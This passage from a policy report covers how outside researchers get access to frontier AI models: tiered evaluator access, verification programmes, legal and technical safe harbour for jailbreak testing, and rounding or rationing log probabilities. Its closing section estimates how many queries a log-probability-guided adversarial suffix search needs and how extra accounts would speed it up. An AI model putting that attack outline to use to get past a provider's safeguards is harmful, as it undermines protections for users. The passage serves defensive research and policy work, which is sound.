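A few organizations get deeper access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the American and British governments' AI institutes and two non-profit organizations, METR and Apollo Research, but notes that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that evaluators often have days rather than weeks to do their work. It proposes three standard levels of access, from queries alone to full access to the model's internals. Log probabilities would fit in the middle level. The European Union's code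 of practice for AI developers already asks signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access, and agreed levels could make that requirement more precise.

Verification programmes control access to models rather than to request features. For example, organizations can get Claude Mythos 5.2 through the Cyber Verification Program. A similar programme could in principle restore prefilling for approved auditors, though it would probably suit universities and companies better than independent researchers.

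### Safe harbour for good-faith testing

Researchers who have the features they need may still be afraid to use them, because jailbreak tests can break a provider's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues report that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. They propose two protections:

- **Legal safe harbour:** the company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws.
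- **Technical safe harbour:** the company doesn't suspend or restrict researchers' accounts because of such research.

Technical protection requires a way to tell researchers from attackers who claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profit organizations could approve accounts, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Independent approval would reduce favouritism, but a careless approver could approve an attacker. Anyone could use an appeal, but only after the suspension has stopped their research.

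A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, the security company HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that organizations can adopt, extending a 2022 version for ordinary software. The US Justice Department also announced in 2022 that it would stop bringing criminal charges over good-faith security research, and CyberScoop presents HackerOne's framework as an attempt to extend similar protection to research on AI safety and unintended behaviour. It is unclear how many AI developers have adopted the framework or whether it has led to more testing.

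Safe harbour gives researchers permission, but it doesn't restore removed features. Even with full legal protection, a researcher can't prefill a reply if the API returns an error.

### Coarser or rationed log probabilities

A provider could also offer everyone less precise log probabilities. Rounding them to the nearest 0.5 would defeat the method that infers number formats and would hide very small changes to a model. Larger changes would remain visible. Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change on a live API only if S was above 1, and rounding could reduce S by at most 0.5. Rounding would slow a suffix search but might not stop it.

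Rationing may separate the two uses better. If each account could request log probabilities 24 times a day, a customer could still check a model every hour, but an attacker's search of 10,000 queries would take more than a year. An attacker who started from a suffix that already worked might need only 200 queries, which would take about eight days, or less with extra accounts. The limit would also be far too low for the newspaper, which sorts thousands of headlines a day. No provider appears to have tried such a limit.
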